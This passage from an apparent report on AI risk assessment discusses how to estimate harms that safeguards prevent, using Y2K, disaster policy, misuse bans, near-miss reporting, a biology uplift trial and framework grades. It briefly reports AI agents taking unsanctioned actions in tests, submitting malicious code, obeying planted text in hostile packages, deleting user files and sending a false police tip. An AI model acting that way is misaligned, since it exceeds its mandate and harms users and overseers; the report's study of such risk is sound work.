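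Y2K was many separate hazards, so no single verdict fits all of them. Repairs to critical systems very probably prevented serious harm at some plants, but replacing equipment that had no clock prevented none. Much of the money probably went on systems that people could have fixed after they failed, but nobody knows how much. The International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". Governments didn't try very hard to find out. Australia, where the estimated cost was A$12 billion, published a 17-page report that didn't try to compare costs and benefits.

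### Who pays for prevention

Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports an argument by Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on Y2K. He argued that the behaviour of private companies proved the money was well spent, because their boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin's account of managers' incentives weakens this argument considerably. A manager who proposed to wait would get little credit if all went well and could face blame or a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who repaired everything was safe, because people would attribute a January without failures to the repairs.

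Politicians seem to have little electoral incentive to prepare for natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

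Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending by testing whether counties that received more of it later suffered less damage. They found that one dollar saved about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and wear. The $7 figure is quite uncertain, since the standard error in their results implies a 95% range of roughly $2 to $13. It is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if the government had already funded the best projects. Even so, saving $2 per dollar within four years would be a good return.

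Voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see what would have happened without it. Healy and Malhotra list this among several possible reasons, but their results suggest it isn't the main one. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They didn't reward relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, even though anyone can see that the debris is gone. Voters may therefore reward relief more than preparedness largely because they like to receive money. Preparedness spending that went directly to individuals would be a good test of this, but the estimate of its effect on votes is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

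Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and favoured candidates who promised it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, while relief follows an event that is already in the news.

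The two studies can be reconciled. People approve of prevention when it is presented to them in a survey or on a ballot paper. To reward prevention in an ordinary election, they would have to notice that a flood didn't happen and remember who paid for the levee. If this is right, prevention will win more support when people vote on it directly, or when officials publicise the work as they do it, than when officials hope for gratitude later.

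The absence of visible harm doesn't by itself lead organisations to spend too much or too little on safeguards. Y2K had a fixed date, wide publicity and managers who could easily be blamed, and organisations probably spent too much. Floods, by contrast, have no fixed date, the government gives their victims relief, and the official who neglected the levee may have left office. If a harm occurs on average once in twenty years, a manager who cuts the safeguard against it has a 77% chance of five years without that harm, during which the cut will look like a saving.

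Most risks in the coding agent's register are more like floods than like Y2K. Nobody knows when a hostile package will arrive, customers would bear much of the loss, and delaying a release costs the developer money now. If the developer based its budget for safeguards on last year's losses, the budget would shrink whenever the safeguards worked. It would do better to base the budget on the estimated risk without safeguards, and to state in advance what evidence would justify a cut. When a law names a risk or a famous incident has drawn attention to it, the incentives are closer to those of Y2K, because everyone will know whom to blame if the harm occurs. A developer could therefore easily spend too much on detecting agents' message boards and too little on making approvals lapse when a package changes owners.

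## Indirect evidence of prevented harms

To base its budget on the risk there would be without safeguards, a developer has to estimate that risk from what it can observe. It can count the requests its safeguards block, record near misses, run tests and experiments, compare products that have different safeguards, or ask forecasters. None of these methods measures prevented harms directly, so the developer has to add assumptions, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on them.

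### Blocked requests and banned accounts

AI developers refuse some requests automatically and ban accounts they catch breaking their rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and data theft. An Associated Press story on radio station WDBO's website said Anthropic had "blocked efforts" by bad actors.

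Calling several of these cases "blocked" is misleading, because the attackers had already done harm before they were banned. Anthropic describes criminals it believes to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also broke into a software company and copied data in bulk within hours, and one attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. Banning such people may still prevent later thefts.

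The number of bans is also a poor measure of how much misuse there is. If bans double next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become better at finding it. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. A separate Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but only included accounts the company knew enough about. Developers also depend on tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

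To get from blocked requests to prevented harms, we need three more numbers:

prevented harms = blocked requests × share truly malicious × chance of harm if not blocked × share not achieved by other means

Suppose a developer blocks 10,000 requests, 2% of them are malicious, one malicious request in 1,000 would have led to harm, and half of those harms would not have happened by other means. (These figures are invented.)

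10,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.1

At that rate, the developer prevents one harm for every 100,000 requests it blocks, and 98,000 of those requests come from people who meant no harm. The result falls to 0.01 if the chance of harm is 0.0001, and rises to 1 if the chance is 0.01.

The other factors are uncertain too. The developer knows how many requests it blocked, and reviewers can estimate the malicious share by reading a random sample, if they can judge people's intentions. If they read 500 requests and find 10 malicious ones, the true share is probably between 1% and 4%. If between 25% and 100% of the harms would not have been achieved by other means, the safeguard could have prevented anywhere from 0.0025 to 4 harms. A developer could make the same safeguard look useless or essential by picking figures within these ranges.

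There is some qualitative evidence about whether people stopped by a safeguard could cause the same harm by other means. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI typically combine it with other tools and sometimes use several companies' models. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI judged to be large and sustained. Refusing to help with one plan would have made little difference to an effort of that size.

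Blocking a malicious user may now prevent more harm than it used to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that attackers used its models to work faster and did not gain new offensive abilities from them. Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Blocking such a person prevents more harm than before if this account is right and they could not do the same with another company's model.

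The formula can be badly wrong even when the average for every factor is correct. Suppose the 200 malicious requests in the example come from 198 amateurs who couldn't have harmed anybody and 2 experts who each had a 10% chance of succeeding. The average chance of harm is still 0.001. Suppose also that half the amateurs would have given up when blocked, but each expert had a 95% chance of finding another tool. The average share not achieved by other means is still about half, so the formula gives 0.1. The true figure is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01, because the people most able to cause harm are also the least likely to need the model. The developer should therefore estimate the last factor for the requests most likely to lead to harm, not for all malicious requests.

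Counting requests can also overstate or understate the harm prevented. One person who rewords the same question forty times adds forty blocked requests but only one possible harm. A criminal who has heard that the model refuses such questions may never ask. The formula omits any harm prevented this way, so the true figure could be higher than the estimate.

### Near misses

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a mistake he reported. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same misunderstanding could have been dangerous in other circumstances.

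The space agency NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots and, unlike an airline, no commercial interest in the result. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation gets limited immunity. NASA protects the pilot's identity and keeps individual reports confidential, but it publishes the lessons in bulletins and keeps a database that anybody can search. Europe combines confidential reporting with common rules on who must report and what they must report, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence*, a paper by the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA.

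A near miss is better evidence than a blocked request because it came closer to causing harm. If an engineer rejects a hostile package that the coding agent has added, the developer knows that somebody published the package, the agent chose it, and the automatic check missed it. The developer still doesn't know whether the package would have worked. Near misses also leave out attacks that earlier safeguards stopped, so a developer with a very good check will record few near misses.

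Incomplete reporting distorts the evidence further. According to the register's figures for CA-07, 4.8 hostile packages a year get past the check, of which engineers reject 3.6 and miss 1.2. If customers report every theft but only a third of the rejections, the developer hears of 1.2 near misses and 1.2 thefts, and concludes that engineers catch half of the packages when they catch three-quarters. If the developer then persuades customers to report everything, recorded near misses will triple although the danger hasn't changed.

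A similar jump may appear in OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, describes a new system under which the company will disclose incidents even when their significance is uncertain. OpenAI also revealed six previously undisclosed incidents from the previous six months. If it discloses more incidents next year, part of the increase will probably come from the new policy.

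Public databases of AI incidents are even less complete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies events in the news as incidents if harm occurred and as hazards if harm could plausibly follow. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes an incident. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classifies the restriction as a hazard because the government feared harm but none had occurred.

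The monitor can therefore include events without harm, but only if journalists write about them, and no journalist will write about an engineer rejecting a package. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports for this reason. News reports also seldom mention how many tasks the agent completed without deleting anything, so a database built on them can't show how often deletions occur.

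The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) sets out a draft plan for an exchange where companies would share AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and cites NASA's system as an example. More than 120 organisations belong to the coalition behind it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

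On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control near-miss" as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks developers to share these events with government centres. The definition would exclude CA-07, because the guidance treats an agent that obeys planted text as following an attacker's instructions. A developer that collected only control near-misses would have no record of the hostile packages its customers' engineers had rejected.

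These schemes lack some of the features that make aviation's reporting schemes work. Accascina points out that the companies' draft has no equivalent of NASA, since governments could take part only as observers. Reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing legal protection for early, candid reports and requiring reports of near misses. It notes that California officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

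Immunity would be harder to justify for a large AI company than for a pilot who misheard a message. In a comment on Accascina's article, reader Justin Philip Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see a plane without anyone reporting it, while the public usually learns about an AI incident only when the company discloses it. The company may not know about the incident either. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. A reporting scheme can't collect near misses that nobody has noticed, so the quality of its data will depend on how closely developers monitor their agents.

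### Tests with safeguards switched off

Testers can switch off safeguards to see what a model does without them. The UK AI Security Institute partly did this in its July 2026 tests, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the testers allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. In the most serious case, an open-source maintainer rejected the agent's malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

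These results are good evidence that the hazard exists. They also include a near miss in which the last safeguard was a stranger who hadn't agreed to take part. But they don't show that the developers' usual safeguards prevent unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, because that requires knowing what happens when the safeguards are on.

Suppose testers repeat the 122 runs with the safeguards on. These are three possible results:

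| Runs with unsanctioned actions, safeguards on | Reduction from 10 in 122 | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | No sign that the safeguards helped |
| 4 | 4.9 percentage points | They may have helped, but the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points |
| 0 | 8.2 percentage points | They very probably helped in this test |

The matching runs must use the same model, tasks, tools and time limit, with only the safeguards changed. For example, if the testers turned the safeguards on and also disconnected the agents from the internet, nearly all the unsanctioned actions would disappear, but the disconnection alone might explain the drop. OpenAI attributes incidents in two outside evaluations to a combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models, so testers may have to separate several causes.

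Even a well-matched comparison measures prevention only in the test. A developer still has to estimate how often real customers give agents similar tasks and access. This is manageable for the coding agent because the developer can copy typical repositories and instructions, plant harmless text on test pages, and compare the results with the package check on and off. It is harder for a terrorist with months to prepare, because nobody knows what a typical attempt looks like.

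### A trial of the hazard itself

Some safeguards stop language models from helping people make biological weapons. If the models wouldn't have helped much, these safeguards prevent little harm, however many requests they block. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help in a physical laboratory. The tasks mimicked the production of a virus without making a dangerous one.

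The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both. For the second group, the researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone, without protocols or teachers, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

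The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter to about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

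The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But people with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, which also suggests that models helped.

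This trial supplies something that counts of blocked requests don't, which is a group of people using other means. If nobody does worse with a model than without one, the two are related by:

share not achieved by other means = 1 − 1 ÷ risk ratio

The share of 0.5 in the earlier example would require a risk ratio of 2. The pooled estimate of 1.42 gives a share of 0.3, and the upper limit of 2.62 gives 0.62. At a ratio of 1 or less, the share is zero, and blocking the models would not have stopped any of these novices. The trial's results are compatible with all of these values.

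The trial does not prove that safeguards on biology are unnecessary. The participants mostly used models released by mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. A more skilled user with a newer model might gain much more. The trial may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are hard to convey in text.

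The trial also doesn't compare models with and without safeguards. A third group using the models with their usual filters would have shown how much of the help the filters remove. But if the models help as little as the pooled estimate suggests, researchers would need a far larger trial to measure how much the filters reduce that help.

### Comparing products, dates and places

Researchers can sometimes compare groups that happened to have different safeguards. Anthropic's misuse report allows such a comparison between products. The cyber operations it describes used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The report's only case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos was illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

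The safeguards probably explain part of this striking difference. But an attacker may have had less access to the protected models or found them too expensive, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. To compare the products fairly, we would need to know how many accounts each had, how long each had been available, and how hard the investigators looked.

Attackers can also switch models. Suppose a developer has two similar models with 50 attackers on each, and adding a safeguard to one makes 45 of its attackers switch to the other. The protected model now has 5 attackers and the unprotected one has 95. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that the safeguard cuts misuse by about 95%, although there are still 100 attackers. The developer can avoid this error by comparing the total across both models before and after the change, but that total would miss any attackers who moved to another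 company's model.

Comparisons over time have a different weakness, because models, attackers and detection methods all change within months. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after the cases it describes. If it finds fewer cases in the next eight months, the safeguards may have worked, or the criminals may have learned to hide. Comparisons between countries seldom work for AI, since the same few models are available in many places and an attacker in one country can rob a company in another. It is also hard to establish that one country prepared less than another, as people found when they argued over Y2K.

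If the coding agent's developer can't give every customer the new package check at once, it could create a better comparison by drawing lots to decide who gets the check in January and who waits until July. It could then compare thefts in the two groups during the first half of the year. The lottery makes it unlikely that careful customers all end up in one group. Attackers might still turn to the unprotected customers, which would exaggerate the benefit. The developer would also have to end the delay if it became clear that people were being robbed because of it.

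### Forecasts with and without safeguards

When nobody can test a harm directly, researchers can ask forecasters to estimate its risk under different conditions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants also estimated how various capabilities and safeguards would change that risk, according to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

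The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These medians imply that safeguards on the models could reduce the annual risk by at most about 1.2 percentage points, which is all the risk that the new capabilities add. That reduction would prevent an average of one epidemic every 83 years. Measures outside the models, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could in principle reduce the baseline risk as well.

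Such forecasts address prevented harm directly, since a forecaster can estimate the risk both with and without a safeguard. But only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other estimate. Forecasters who exaggerate the danger will also tend to exaggerate the safeguard's benefit.

The biology trial was a rare chance to check related forecasts. Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet alone and 27% with language models. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may still have been right that models roughly double the chance of success, because their implied ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's interval.

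According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the uplift more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. A small change was reasonable given the results' wide interval. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so the closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean their forecasts became more accurate.

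### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Comparisons and near-miss records work best for harms that happen often. A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

cases per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' probabilities of harm, and d is the difference between them. Suppose 5% of the coding agent's customers suffer a theft each year without the package check and 2.5% with it. Then p is 0.0375, d is 0.025, and the developer needs about 920 customers in each group for a year. A developer with a few thousand customers could therefore find out whether the check works.

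For the epidemic, the experts' medians are 1.5% and 0.3%. If safeguards account for the whole difference, p is 0.009, d is 0.012, and the rule gives about 990. A case here is one year of the whole world, so researchers would need nearly a thousand years with the safeguards and another thousand without them. Adding more countries wouldn't help much, because an epidemic crosses borders.

The formula for blocked requests is also more reliable for common harms than for rare ones. A developer can follow up a sample of attempted scams to see how often they succeed, but it has no comparable sample of attempted epidemics. A reviewer who reads a suspicious biology question can't tell whether its chance of leading to an epidemic is one in 10,000 or one in 10 million, a difference that changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000.

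Ordinary near misses can be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A hundred rejected packages could give a good estimate of how often engineers catch ordinary password thieves, but not of how often they would catch an attack like the one in the time-zone story, because customers approved that package while it was still harmless. A developer that measured its safety by counting ordinary near misses could reduce the count every year and remain just as exposed to that kind of attack.

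Without catastrophes to study, researchers can measure the steps that lead to them, which people can attempt safely and often. Hong and colleagues did this for a few laboratory skills. But a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause it, can obtain materials and avoids detection, none of which the trial measured. The forecasters seem to have taken this into account. They predicted that the risk of an outbreak would only double if a future version of the trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. That prediction relies on their judgement about the steps outside the laboratory, which the trial can't test.

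## Judging a risk review

A review has a sound process if competent people used suitable methods, recorded what they did and felt free to disagree. Its contents are accurate if it lists the real risks, leaves out imaginary ones and gets the estimates roughly right. It leads to better decisions if the developer then does something more sensible than it would have done anyway. A review can meet any one of these three standards and fail the other two, as in these invented reviews of the coding agent:

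| Review | Process | Contents | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team spends a week on two methods with outside experts. It misses the customers' automated tests, and the developer releases the agent as planned. | Sound | Inaccurate | No better |
| One engineer writes down all the important risks from memory in an afternoon. Nobody reads the list. | Poor | Accurate | No better |
| A team copies an old register and wildly overestimates the danger of planted text. The alarmed developer appoints a duty officer who can stop the agent at night, which customers needed for other reasons. | Poor | Inaccurate | Better |

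Outsiders mostly grade a review's process because that is the easiest part to check. But a sound process matters mainly because it should improve the review's contents and decisions, and it doesn't always do so. Both workshops in the London clinic used a recognised method with experienced facilitators, and each missed dozens of the risks that the other found.

### Grading developers' frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers. SaferAI is the non-profit behind the cyberattack models described earlier. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%. Frameworks scored higher for saying a company "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" doing it.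 Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Companies scored between 7% and 32% on risk identification, with a median of 16% and OpenAI scoring highest. This part of the assessment covered how companies classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and trace the path from a risk to a harm. OpenAI scored 63% on classifying known risks. Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) scored highest on tracing paths to harm because they had published concrete scenarios or steps.

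Nearly every company scored 0% on finding new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 hinted that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for emerging ones, but no company committed to a procedure for finding them.

A score of 16% measures how closely a company's document matches an ideal that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not the share of its risks that the company finds. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would still score only 47% for risk identification. But that is nearly three times the median, so most companies could score much higher by adopting provisions that others already have.

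Several frameworks have changed since then. The assessment covered Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and both Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has newer grades from a panel of seven experts, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. This table compares them with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

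| Company | Frameworks, winter | Frameworks, summer | Risk assessment, winter | Risk assessment, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | D− |

The first pair of grades is for published documents and the second is for the assessments that companies carried out. Anthropic's grade rose for its documents and fell for its assessments. The changes are small enough to be partly noise, since the panel gained a member and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The index doesn't grade risk identification separately, so it has no figure to compare with the 16%. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

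### Documents and practice

Critics can object that this kind of grading rewards good writing. A company that searches hard for new risks but doesn't publish its procedure gets the same 0% as one that never looks. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they couldn't tell whether it was a lasting practice or a discontinued experiment.

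xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month later, contained no such thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores can be wrong in both directions. They reply that a framework exists so that outsiders can hold the company to it, and that they chose criteria companies ought to document in public. This is a good defense of the scores as a measure of accountability, because a company that has published no procedure for finding new risks can drop a private one without outsiders noticing. But the scores still don't measure safety. The 0% for new risks means only that the public has no assurance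 that companies look for them.

The law may bring documents and practice closer together. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. It could also backfire, since a cautious lawyer might advise a company to delete its most specific promises so that it can't be fined for breaking them.

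### Testing the contents

To test a list's accuracy before anything goes wrong, a developer can ask a second team to review the same system without seeing the first team's list, then compare the two. Using the capture–recapture method, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both teams missed. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar check for numerical estimates, comparing models built on different assumptions. If the results are similar, we can have more confidence in them, and if they aren't, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

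Suppose one team expects 0.5 thefts a year from the coding agent and another expects 5. Both conclude that making approvals expire would prevent half of them, and that a better package check would prevent a quarter. The developer then knows which safeguard to add first, but not whether it may release the agent, because it tolerates one theft a year and the two estimates fall on either side of that limit.

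A developer can also plant hazards. Airport security services do this when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice. For the coding agent, someone outside the review team could alter ten details in the test version and its documentation, so that, for example, the package check lets everything through when it runs out of time. If the team finds seven of the ten and also lists 28 genuine risks, a simple estimate of the number of genuine risks is:

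28 ÷ 0.7 = 40

With only ten planted hazards, the team's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the total could be from 30 to 80. The estimate also assumes that planted hazards are as hard to find as real ones. People can plant only hazards they can imagine, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the team can find risks the planters didn't imagine.

Planted hazards are more useful for finding out where a review drops risks. If assessors mention seven of the ten in discussion but only four reach the final register, the developer needs to find out who removed the other three and why, rather than look for a more imaginative team.

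A third test is to write early signs into the register, each with a date and a probability. The coding agent's developer might write these in January:

| Early sign | Deadline | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weekly search finds planted text on more than 100 programming sites. | 1 March | 80% | Happened |
| Most engineers approve new packages in under 20 seconds. | 1 June | 60% | Happened |
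| An attacker registers a package name that the agent invented. | 1 September | 30% | Did not happen |

The usual way to score such forecasts is to count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from the probability, square the difference and take the average. A lower score is better:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.29, and 0.29 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but a register with fifty signs could give a useful result within a year.

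Early signs are useful mainly because they can still appear when a safeguard prevents the harm. Strangers will plant text on web pages whether or not the developer blocks it, so the developer can protect its customers and still learn whether its assessors were right. If people instead score a risk register against later harms, assessors who correctly identified a risk can look wrong because a safeguard worked. However, an early sign tests only the first steps towards a harm. For example, planted text could appear on every programming site while the agent ignored all of it.

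One real case suggests that such signs can appear well before a problem is widely known. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists at major outlets reported on the issue. But the researchers found this by looking back, already knowing which topic to search for. The evidence would have been much stronger if an assessor had named that sign in advance.

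People have tried few of these tests on reviews of AI systems. No study described in earlier sections had independent teams review the same AI product with the same method, or planted hazards for assessors to find. Researchers have trained language models with hidden flaws and asked auditors to discover them, which is a similar test, but searching one model is a narrower task than reviewing a product and its surroundings. Dated early signs also seem to be rare. Ten of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside their models, such as what attackers can do.

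### Validating a risk model

Engineers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not solve this problem, though they suggested some partial checks.

One is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change one input at a time and see how much the result moves. The earlier fault tree gave 1.5 hostile packages a year. It assumed that package names invented by the agent lead to 0.5 hostile changes a month. If the true figure is anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the result ranges only from about 1.3 to 1.8. If engineers miss anywhere from a tenth of hostile packages to all of them, the result ranges from 0.6 to 6. The developer should therefore spend its research budget on observing how often engineers miss hostile packages, since only that input could bring the estimate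 below one a year.

A related check uses Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a result among its inputs. Analysts add the inputs in every possible order and average the difference each one makes. If the same inputs turn out to be the most important whichever experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent. It can still be wrong, since the fault tree would pass both checks even with its most dangerous branch missing.

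The workshop's experts also proposed testing one part of a model at a time. For example, researchers could run a trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's assumption. They have to make the comparison before they add the result to the model, because afterward the two will match automatically. The biology trial described earlier tested forecasters in this way.

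A risk model may be wrong even if every part of it passes review, because most current models treat the parts as independent. Suppose an attack has two steps and half of all attackers can complete each one. A quarter of attacks succeed if the two abilities are unrelated, but half succeed if the same people are good at both. Jackson and colleagues think such strong links are likely, since an AI system that writes better malware will probably also be better at hiding it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and nobody has the data to estimate all of those links.

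Checking whether a model's assumptions are still true is easier. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the degree of confidence in it, and reviewing the model when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new type of attack. An annual review would come too late after such a release, and would be pointless in a year with no relevant changes.

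### Whether the review changed anything

A review can affect a release, a safeguard or a budget. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers have said their tests can no longer rule out dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced stricter protections in 2025 on those grounds. A published report of this kind is more useful than a long list of tests that a model passed, because readers can see both the finding and what the company did about it. Budgets are much harder to follow. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on model security because companies rarely disclose it.

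The best-known release decision of early 2026 was about Anthropic's model Mythos. The model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and it could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies judged such models too consequential to release without strong restrictions. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security.

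Outsiders can verify that Anthropic restricted Mythos. They can also verify part of the hazard, because software makers can confirm a vulnerability once somebody reports it. Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But outsiders can't verify whether a risk review caused the decision to restrict Mythos. A company might also hold back a model because it is expensive to run, or because a reputation for danger attracts attention. The Commerce Department's order doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right about Fable 5, since officials can restrict a model's export because of who might obtain it, even if they think its safeguards are good.

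The April 2026 version of Anthropic's written policy set thresholds for dangerous weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not for cyber offence, which the company covered in a separate document written for compliance. If restricting Mythos was a good decision, the company deserves credit for reaching it, as it seems to have done, without a threshold for cyber offence in its main policy. But nobody could have predicted the decision from that policy or relied on it in advance.

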